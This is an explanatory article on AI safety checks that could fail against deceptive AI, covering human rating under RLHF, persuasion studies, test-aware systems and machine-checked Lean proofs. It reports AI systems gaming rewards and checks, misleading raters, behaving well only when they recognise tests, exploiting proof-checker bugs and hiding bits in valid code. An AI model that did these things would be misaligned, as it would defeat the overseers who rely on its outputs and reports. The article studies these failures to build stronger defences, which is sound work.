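# Safety methods for AI systems that may deceive beyond human detection

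## Why human judgement may fail as a safety check

Safety methods for artificial intelligence (AI) are procedures for finding out whether a system will behave acceptably, and for changing it if it will not. Most methods in everyday use for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend at some point on a person to review what the system did and recognise bad behaviour. These are called human-judgement-based methods, and they work as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a system could deceive people better than they can detect deception, they would approve it whether or not it was safe, so their approval would no longer be evidence of safety.

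Researchers have proposed several replacements for human judgement, including mathematical proofs that a small program can check, measurements of the numbers inside a neural network, AI systems that check other AI systems, and designs that leave a system with nothing to hide. How much these are worth depends on how badly human judgement fails. The evidence on that is often cited, but it is more mixed than the citations suggest.

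### Where people do the checking

The best-known current method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works during training. People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. R-human is the approval of an actual person, usually one with little time. R-train is the reward model's score, which approximates that approval. Training raises R-train, but whether it also raises R* depends on how closely approval tracks correctness. Where the two differ, training favours answers that look right.

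Other checks come later. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour before its release and record the harm they notice. In expert review, a specialist such as a virologist or a security engineer reads the model's output and estimates how sound or dangerous it is. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers read this text for signs of trouble. According to Financial Express, OpenAI reported in 2026 that this reasoning had become a weaker signal in its newest flagship model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

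A wrong answer that a checker misses may be a mistake rather than strategic deception, in which a system causes an overseer to believe something false because that belief serves the system's goal. "Goal" here need not imply a mind. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues, defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The survey deliberately leaves open whether AI systems literally believe or want anything.

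The trusted base of a method is everything that must be correct and untampered with for its verdict to hold. For a human rating, this includes the rater's knowledge, attention and resistance to persuasion, as well as the material on the rater's screen, most of which is written by the system under examination. A rating can fail because the rater lacks the expertise to see a fault, or because a competent rater abandons a correct suspicion after reading a persuasive answer. It can also fail when the rater judges the behaviour correctly, if the system behaved properly only because it recognised a test.

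### How well people detect lies

The standard measurement of how well people detect lies comes from studies of people lying to people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed the honesty of strangers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each considered 16 messages of about 52 seconds. Usually half the messages were lies, so guessing would give 50%, and the judges averaged 54%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, which reflects a general tendency to believe people. Average accuracy was stable across studies. Groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but chance variation in small groups accounts for nearly half of the variance, and Bond and DePaulo estimate the true standard deviation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points.

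A verdict of "honest" from these judges is only weak evidence that a statement is true. They judged 53% of lies and 61% of truths to be honest, so the verdict multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.53/0.61, or about 0.87. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a lie would still put it at 46%.

Practice does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked for individuals with a gift for it. The top scores, around 75%, were no higher than the best scores that guessing would have produced, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

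How much of this applies to AI is debatable. Bond and DePaulo excluded every study in which the judges had training or technical aids, or knew the speaker, and only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive to succeed. They also caution that 54% does not mean people have no ability to detect lies, because the effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists have measured. An auditor of an AI system can run it again, compare its statements with records and spend a week on the audit. The 54% figure is for unaided intuition, so it is strongest as evidence against trusting a system on the basis of how sincere it seems.

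### When the checker knows too little

In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that was so far from accepted practice that Go players thought the operator had made an error. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. David Silver of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, tells the story in an interview, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 cases of AI systems surprising expert researchers. The experts' mistake was harmless, but people who could not recognise that the move was good would presumably also miss an equally deep flaw. In a number of the other cases, a system satisfied the letter of its reward but not the intention behind it, in ways its developers had not foreseen.

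Having too little time affects human judgement in much the same way as having too little knowledge. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with independently known answers. In one, 35 experienced readers were given a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's answer and argument. They had three minutes to decide which of the two answers was correct. In the other, ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged output from small models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it.

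| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgements in error, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general-purpose reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models' outputs were correct. Even before the training, human evaluators misjudged about three in ten programs and four in ten answers about passages. After it, they accepted far more of the wrong outputs, although they spent the same or slightly more effort checking. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests evaluators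 wrote.

Other researchers have widely cited the experiment as a natural case of training that teaches deception, but that reading is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions, training can only reward a model for sounding right. When the three researchers supplied full passages, switched to a newer model that could process them in full, and had it reason step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result.

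A check in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* complicates this a little. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the choice of model mattered as well as the missing text. The critique retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they reply that cutting long inputs is common practice and that real raters also lack the time to check long documents.

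The experiment still shows that people with a few minutes to spare accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after training. But it now offers little support for the inference that ordinary RLHF produces such models by default. There are other reasons to worry that it might. Even Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

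### When the answer persuades

Knowledge protects checkers only if they keep using it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, with analysis plans registered in advance. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or a commercial AI model, and participants did not know which.

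The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time for research, and earned more the closer they came to the AI's effect. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with under 7 pence for canvassers.

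The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it said more. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters they had coached for two further sessions. An overseer could impose the same limits, but the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion.

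The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This offers limited reassurance for a safety check, since the decision to approve a system may come soon after the conversation. A more serious limit of the evidence is that the participants were survey respondents discussing policy, where people can legitimately disagree. They had not been asked to catch errors, and they had no tools or colleagues to help. The experiments show that current systems are more persuasive than skilled people in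 text, but they don't show how well a trained auditor would do against a system with something to conceal.

### When the system recognises the test

A check can also fail when the checker makes no mistake. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky imagines developers who change their training method and then see fewer deceptive incidents. The drop could mean that the system has become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at working out when it would get caught. He compares this to the Volkswagen engines that switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators can test a car on the road, but developers cannot safely test how a system behaves when it has a real chance to take power from people.

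Even early, simple AI systems behaved differently when tested. *AI Deception* cites simulated agents that learned to play dead during a safety test meant to detect the fastest replicators. More recently, Financial Express reports that the UK AI Security Institute noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised a cybersecurity exercise as a simulation, which may have affected its behaviour. Researchers have begun to measure such recognition from the numbers inside a model.

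If testers run 3,000 independent tests and see no failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/3000, or 0.1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At any higher failure rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A system that handles a million tasks a day could stay within this bound and still fail a thousand times daily.

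It also assumes that the tests resemble deployment and that the testers notice every failure. Let r be the share of tests that the system cannot tell from real use, and s the share of failures that the testers notice. If the system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the bound becomes roughly

3 / (3000 × r × s).

If testers notice 47% of failures, the rate at which Bond and DePaulo's judges caught lies, their upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.2%, instead of the 0.1% they would get by noticing every failure. If the system also recognises 99 of every 100 tests and behaves well in them, the bound rises to about 20%. If it recognises every test, or if testers notice none of its failures, no number of tests gives any bound. When a machine cannot respond to a test as a test, engineers can usually make nearly every test show how it would behave in use. With a test-aware deceiver,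 testers don't know what share of tests it recognises or what share of its failures they notice, and both depend partly on the system.

### What any replacement has to answer

None of this evidence comes from an AI system that hid dangerous behaviour from competent, well-equipped auditors. Some people who build AI systems expect this to happen. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) reports that at least 24 sources at the two companies spoke to the news site Axios in November 2026, and that one researcher said of models smarter than people that "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". This is a second-hand report of an unnamed source's opinion about future systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that holding a model back from release while continuing to develop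 it does not make it safe.

Developers do still catch some deception. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Financial Express summarises. However, developers cannot tell from the cases they catch how many they missed. The evidence makes deception beyond human detection more plausible but does not establish it as a general fact. It is still worth preparing for, because the ordinary checks would be poor at showing when it had begun.

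Four questions apply to every proposed replacement, and human rating shows how they work.

1. **What must be trusted?** For a rating, the trusted base is the rater, the information the rater sees, and the reward model that imitates the rater.
2. **Can the system under examination influence it?** Here it can, because its own output is what the rater reads. The same holds for a system that controls a security camera, which could go on showing a diamond in its case after a thief had taken it.
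3. **What exactly does a positive result establish?** A good rating establishes that a particular person approved of a particular output. Safety in deployment is a further inference.
4. **Where does human judgement return?** In a rating it never leaves. A mathematical proof seems to do without it, yet someone still has to decide what the proof should be about.

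## Machine-checked proofs that no person can follow

People can accept a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A rater who approves a chatbot's answer may have missed an error or been swayed by a persuasive argument. Persuasion can't affect whether a formal proof passes, because every step must follow from a fixed logical rule, and a small program called a proof checker can verify that it does. The part of the checker that accepts or rejects the proof is called the kernel.

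Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof takes 30 steps and ten moves are possible at each step, there are 10^30 possible sequences to search, but checking the right one takes only 30 steps. Mathematicians use insight to avoid most of the search and AI systems have their own ways of doing so, but the check is the same however the proof was found.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A deceptive AI system can withhold a proof from a sound checker or submit a faulty one, but it cannot get a false claim accepted. A sound checker may still reject a valid proof, which wastes effort but does not mislead anyone.

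The best-known tool for checking AI-written mathematics is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. The non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization now develops it. In *Lean*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Subramanian (2026) says Lean suits AI because its small trusted kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources.

### From statement to verdict

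Work in Lean starts with a formal statement, which is the specification the proof must meet. The statement's meaning depends on the formal definitions of the terms it uses, such as "prime number".

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean users seldom write the complete object, called a proof term, by hand. Instead they run tactics, small programs that look for the next step and add it to the term.

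The kernel then works out the type of the finished term and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce.

Finally, a command lists the proof's axioms, the claims it uses without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: two statements are equal if each implies the other, an element can be chosen from any nonempty collection, and equivalent objects become equal when mathematicians group them together. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation, because an author can "prove" a theorem in one line by adding the theorem itself as an axiom.

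A small example shows how little understanding the check requires. The claim is that 0 + n = n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. Lean defines addition by two rules: m + 0 = m, and m + (k + 1) = (m + k) + 1. Neither rule directly gives 0 + n = n for every n, so the claim needs a proof.

- For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0.
- Suppose that 0 + k = k for some number k. The second rule turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, and the supposition turns that into k + 1.

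The claim therefore holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, so by induction it holds for every natural number. At each step the kernel only has to check that an expression fits a rule. False claims fail mechanically too. Slides by de Moura include the false claim that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 2, 3. Lean simplifies this to "False" and reports that the goal remains unsolved.

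### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to every complex number s except 1. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average distribution.

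Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Nobody could read that much, and Alpöge acknowledges that it uses methods he has not mastered. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, 2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the announcement came in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. A formal check does not depend on whether the author fully understands his own proof or whether his employer stands to gain from it, though both facts would have raised considerable suspicion in ordinary peer review.

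The check took about a day. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint declaration certifying both the theorem's statement and its proof. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. *Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, lists four things the verifiers examined: the formulation of the problem, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem matched the expected one, and whether its proof was valid.

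Claude did not write the formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described one in Mathlib more than a year earlier. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result in the same area. This is some evidence that the underlying definitions are right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made known theorems harder to prove. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proved Mathlib's version.

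A machine had to compare the two because a Lean file can display a familiar statement that means something else. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued that people should take such a mismatch as seriously as a kernel bug. He wanted a checker that was reasonably safe for "adversarial situations like AI-generated proofs".

Another danger is that Lean source code runs while Lean compiles it, so a hostile file could interfere with the process that is supposed to check it. Lean's manual recommends extra precautions for proofs that may be malicious, and names unaligned AI as one such case. The main precaution is a tool called comparator:

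1. Someone trustworthy writes the intended statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator compiles this file and the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can touch, and exports the results as plain data.
3. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both exports, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It replays the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for them, through external checkers.

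The people who verified the Riemann proof took the same precaution, working from an inert export so that any harmful code in the original files could not affect their checks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks. The table combines accounts of his log in HeadTopics and a Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), with Mint's description of the joint statement.

| Checker | Language | Result on the Riemann proof |
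|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | C++ | All files compiled; replay of the complete export still running on 22 November |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the complete export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the complete export in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-ron | Rust | Named in the joint statement among the checkers used |

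Sutherland found only the three standard axioms. The verified theorems also include the generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

Con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These soundness proofs remove much of the worry about programming errors, but they can't remove every assumption. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker for such a logic is sound must assume something the logic cannot prove. Some other program also has to check the soundness proof. The trusted base for the Riemann result is still small compared with 17 million lines. It consists of the checkers, the export and comparison tools, the computers that ran them, and Mathlib's definitions.

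### Bugs in the checkers

A checker is itself software, and if it accepts one falsehood, none of its results can be trusted. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who can prove "False" once can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, or its negation, in a few more lines.

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs of this kind within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process. Such a program already had more direct ways to cheat, and comparator's users were safe because comparator keeps the program separate from the kernel.

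The other bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it, though the conjecture remains open. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

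Lean's kernel had left out a check. Lean lets users define new types that contain other structures, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. For such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, this step dropped the parameter and the kernel never examined it. An author could hide an ill-formed expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's logic was sound, but the kernel failed to enforce one of the logic's requirements. The notes for Lean version 4.32.2 acknowledge that the flaw survived export, so comparator offered no protection when it relied on Lean's kernel alone.

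Checking a proof with more than one program is supposed to catch such errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Nanoda did not share the July bug, since it examined the neglected parameter. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated flaw. That version failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression, so it wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. The nanoda flaw had been public for about a week, and a repaired version was available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the flaw.

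The statistical case for extra checkers is weaker against an adversary. If two checkers each missed one in a thousand bad proofs, independently and at random, both would miss the same bad proof only one time in a million. But an adversary who knows a flaw in each can exploit both in a single file. Extra checkers still make an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in each one and has to make the exploits work together. They help less when they share a design. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel, because its developers had ported that part from the original.

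An AI system can cheat without planning to deceive anyone. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command called `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this fault in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs. They expect systems trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

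Sometimes the kernel works properly but the user overlooks its warning. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean 4.33.1 to mark a few absurd lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The trick used a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. Because the proof depended on trusting the compiler, the list of axioms showed a fourth entry, which would have made anyone who read it suspicious.

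Other proof assistants besides Lean have had such bugs. People working with Claude found seven in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many others have had soundness bugs. AI helped find several of these bugs, which is useful if they are reported, but an AI system that keeps one for later use is dangerous.

After the July bugs, the Lean FRO promised more testing and more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site already running by then, tests more than a dozen checkers, including one written in assembly language, on the same cases. Attempts to prove checkers correct also uncover faults. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a partial proof of this kind and describes a soundness bug found during the work.

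Quick repairs to a proof checker are valuable because anyone can then repeat an old check. The exported Riemann proof can be rechecked with a corrected version of nanoda in half an hour. If a newly discovered bug had let a false theorem through, the rerun would probably expose it, but it could not undo a decision someone had already made based on the first result.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

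Even a perfect checker establishes only that a proof meets its formal statement, which may itself be wrong. To see how often this happens, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers, along with later versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automated tools raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the tools also supplied mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradicted each other.

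Neither figure is an error rate, because many warnings point to possible problems that turn out to be harmless, and the audit counted the same problem again in each version. Half of the 398 certified faults come from one collection, ProverBench, which contained 199 axioms that a solver can "prove" just by citing them.

Other faults would be hard to spot even for someone reading the statement. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives 0. These conventions are consistent, but they can change the meaning of a formula that looks right. One ProverBench problem had two variables swapped before anyone translated it into Lean, so a faithful translation produced a false theorem. In another collection, an early version of a problem had assumptions that nothing could satisfy, which made any conclusion provable.

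Such faults can make a prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. A statement that leaves out part of the intended problem is easier to prove, which makes a prover look better. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database, by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

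AI reviewers cannot yet replace people in checking formal statements. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. Human experts make the final decision in the audit. If the reviewer might be deceptive, that is another reason not to let it decide alone.

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is much less likely to be wrong than that of a typical benchmark problem. Specialists wrote it for a library that many other mathematicians use, whereas language models translate most benchmark problems into Lean in bulk. In both cases, though, the proof-checking kernel cannot confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the original problem.

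### What people still need to understand

By December 2026 no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the Riemann proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Much of the remaining work is explaining the proof, which mathematicians value for its own sake, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true does not have to wait for that explanation.

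An earlier case involved a proof written by a person. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the Lean community to check one of his theorems because he still had "some small lingering doubts". According to slides from Lean, Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it, all without fully understanding it. The check gave Scholze a kind of assurance that he had not got from his own judgement.

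People can therefore rely on a proof they cannot follow, provided they understand the statement it proves and trust the checker. In the Riemann case, they have to judge a short statement and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. They were also lucky that people had written the specification before Claude produced the proof, so Claude had no opportunity to weaken it.

If the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, it can deceive people through the statement, and their only defence is to read it carefully. Checking the statement gets harder as the subject moves away from mathematics. The requirements for real software can run to many pages, and there is no agreed formal definition of "harm". A valid proof also establishes only the theorem, not the honesty of the system that found it. Claude's success with the Riemann Hypothesis is no evidence that Claude would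 be honest about claims a kernel cannot check.

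## Proving that software meets its specification

A computer program follows exact rules, so people can state theorems about it and check the proofs by computer. This is useful when an AI system writes the program, because a person reading the code may miss a flaw that the system hid on purpose. Formal verification replaces that reading with a proof that the program meets its specification for every input the specification covers.

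### Code that arrives with a proof

George Necula described the basic arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He had in mind small programs from strangers, such as packet filters, which run inside the core of an operating system and sort network traffic. An AI system can take the stranger's place:

1. The user writes the specification. Necula's example was a safety policy under which a program may read and write only its own share of memory.
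2. The AI delivers a program together with a proof.
3. The user's own software works out, from the program and the specification, exactly which statement needs a proof. The AI therefore can't substitute an easier one.
4. A proof checker tests the proof against that statement, and the user runs the program only if the proof passes.

The user does not need to know who wrote the program or why. If someone alters the code before it reaches the user, the proof either no longer fits the code or shows that the altered program also meets the specification. The first step then becomes the difficult one.

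A specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the result. Suppose someone asks an AI for a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers. The precondition is that the input is such a list. The postcondition has to require that the output is in order, with no number larger than the one after it, and, less obviously, that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, the routine could discard its input and return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Requiring only that the ordered output have the same length as the input wouldn't help much, since the routine could return a row of zeros.

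Suppose a specification requires a sorting routine to return the same items it was given, in sorted order. For plain numbers, exactly one output is correct, but for records there can be many. If the task is to sort people by age and ten of them are 40, the routine can list those ten in any of 3,628,800 orders. A deceptive author could use that choice to pass on about 21 bits of hidden information, and the routine could still be proved to meet its specification. Requiring people of the same age to stay in their original order prevents this, but whoever writes the specification has to think of including that requirement.

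Real theorems have similar gaps. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, for any data under 1 GB and every compression level. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which would presumably have caught this.

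### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind has applied the idea on a much larger scale to Signal, a protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The proofs are about the compiled binary, the instructions the processor executes, rather than the source code that programmers read. The difference matters if the author or the tools may be hostile. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source.

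The work combined people with AI agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main stages:

1. **A model of the processor.** Agents wrote Lean definitions of the instructions of AArch64, a widely used family of Arm processors. The definitions also cover registers, memory, system calls and the behaviour of Linux processes.
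2. **Specifications.** Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. One goal is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access to a device.
3. **Proofs about the protocol.** About 1.2 million lines of Lean check the mathematical reasoning behind Signal's design.
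4. **Proofs about the binary.** Another 5.3 million lines connect the compiled instructions to that reasoning.
5. **Checking and review.** Lean's kernel checked the proofs against the approved specifications. Agents then audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. That is 0.4% as much text, but still as long as a substantial book. Chaudhuri and colleagues say most of the effort went into specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," they write, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

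To test the specifications, the researchers put two old, fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved the faulty version insecure. The specifications therefore rule out at least two real bugs, but two bugs known in advance give little idea of how many others the specifications would miss. The main analysis found no new vulnerabilities.

The 1% that the agents flagged is limited evidence, because a deceptive agent could leave the most suspicious part out of its list. The experts' review of every specification avoids this problem, since they did not rely on agents to choose what to read. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told WIRED that he does not want AI systems to write both the goals and the proofs, because they would then be taking exams they had set themselves.

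### How much work a proof takes

DeepMind said the Signal work took four weeks. Tom's Hardware compares this with twenty years for seL4, a small operating system kernel, and six for CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. But the seL4 figure is in person-years, the team's combined working time, and the project took far fewer calendar years. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. For CompCert, Xavier Leroy reported about three person-years in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009). The figure of six is probably also in person-years and for a later, larger version.

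| Project | What the proof covers | Size of the formal work | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years, including tools |
| CompCert, 2009 | Translation from a large part of C to assembly code | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years |
| SymCrypt, 2026 | 16,680 lines of Rust | 237,160 lines | No total; about a week of agent time and a few days of review for a new algorithm |
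| libsignal, 2026 | Core encryption code, as an Arm binary | About 6.5 million lines | Four weeks, cost undisclosed |

These figures don't precisely measure how much AI has saved. Four calendar weeks could include a great deal of human work and computing, and DeepMind had a head start from earlier verification of parts of Signal, such as the proofs about the core of one newer component described in Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. The recent port of CompCert to Lean is easier to compare with its predecessor. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents completed the port in six weeks, but they had a finished proof to follow.

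There is independent evidence that such proofs prevent errors. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found that every compiler translated some of them wrongly. CompCert's errors were in unverified parts or came from an incomplete description of the processor. Even after about six years of processor time spent on testing, the researchers had found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that they found in the same part of other compilers.

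Microsoft is applying a related method to SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and its Azure cloud. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) use two programs to translate code from the Rust programming language into Lean. They then prove that the translated code does what a public standard requires. Their Lean version of each standard follows the original almost line by line, so a reviewer can easily compare the two. These specifications also run as programs, so the researchers test them on official examples with known answers.

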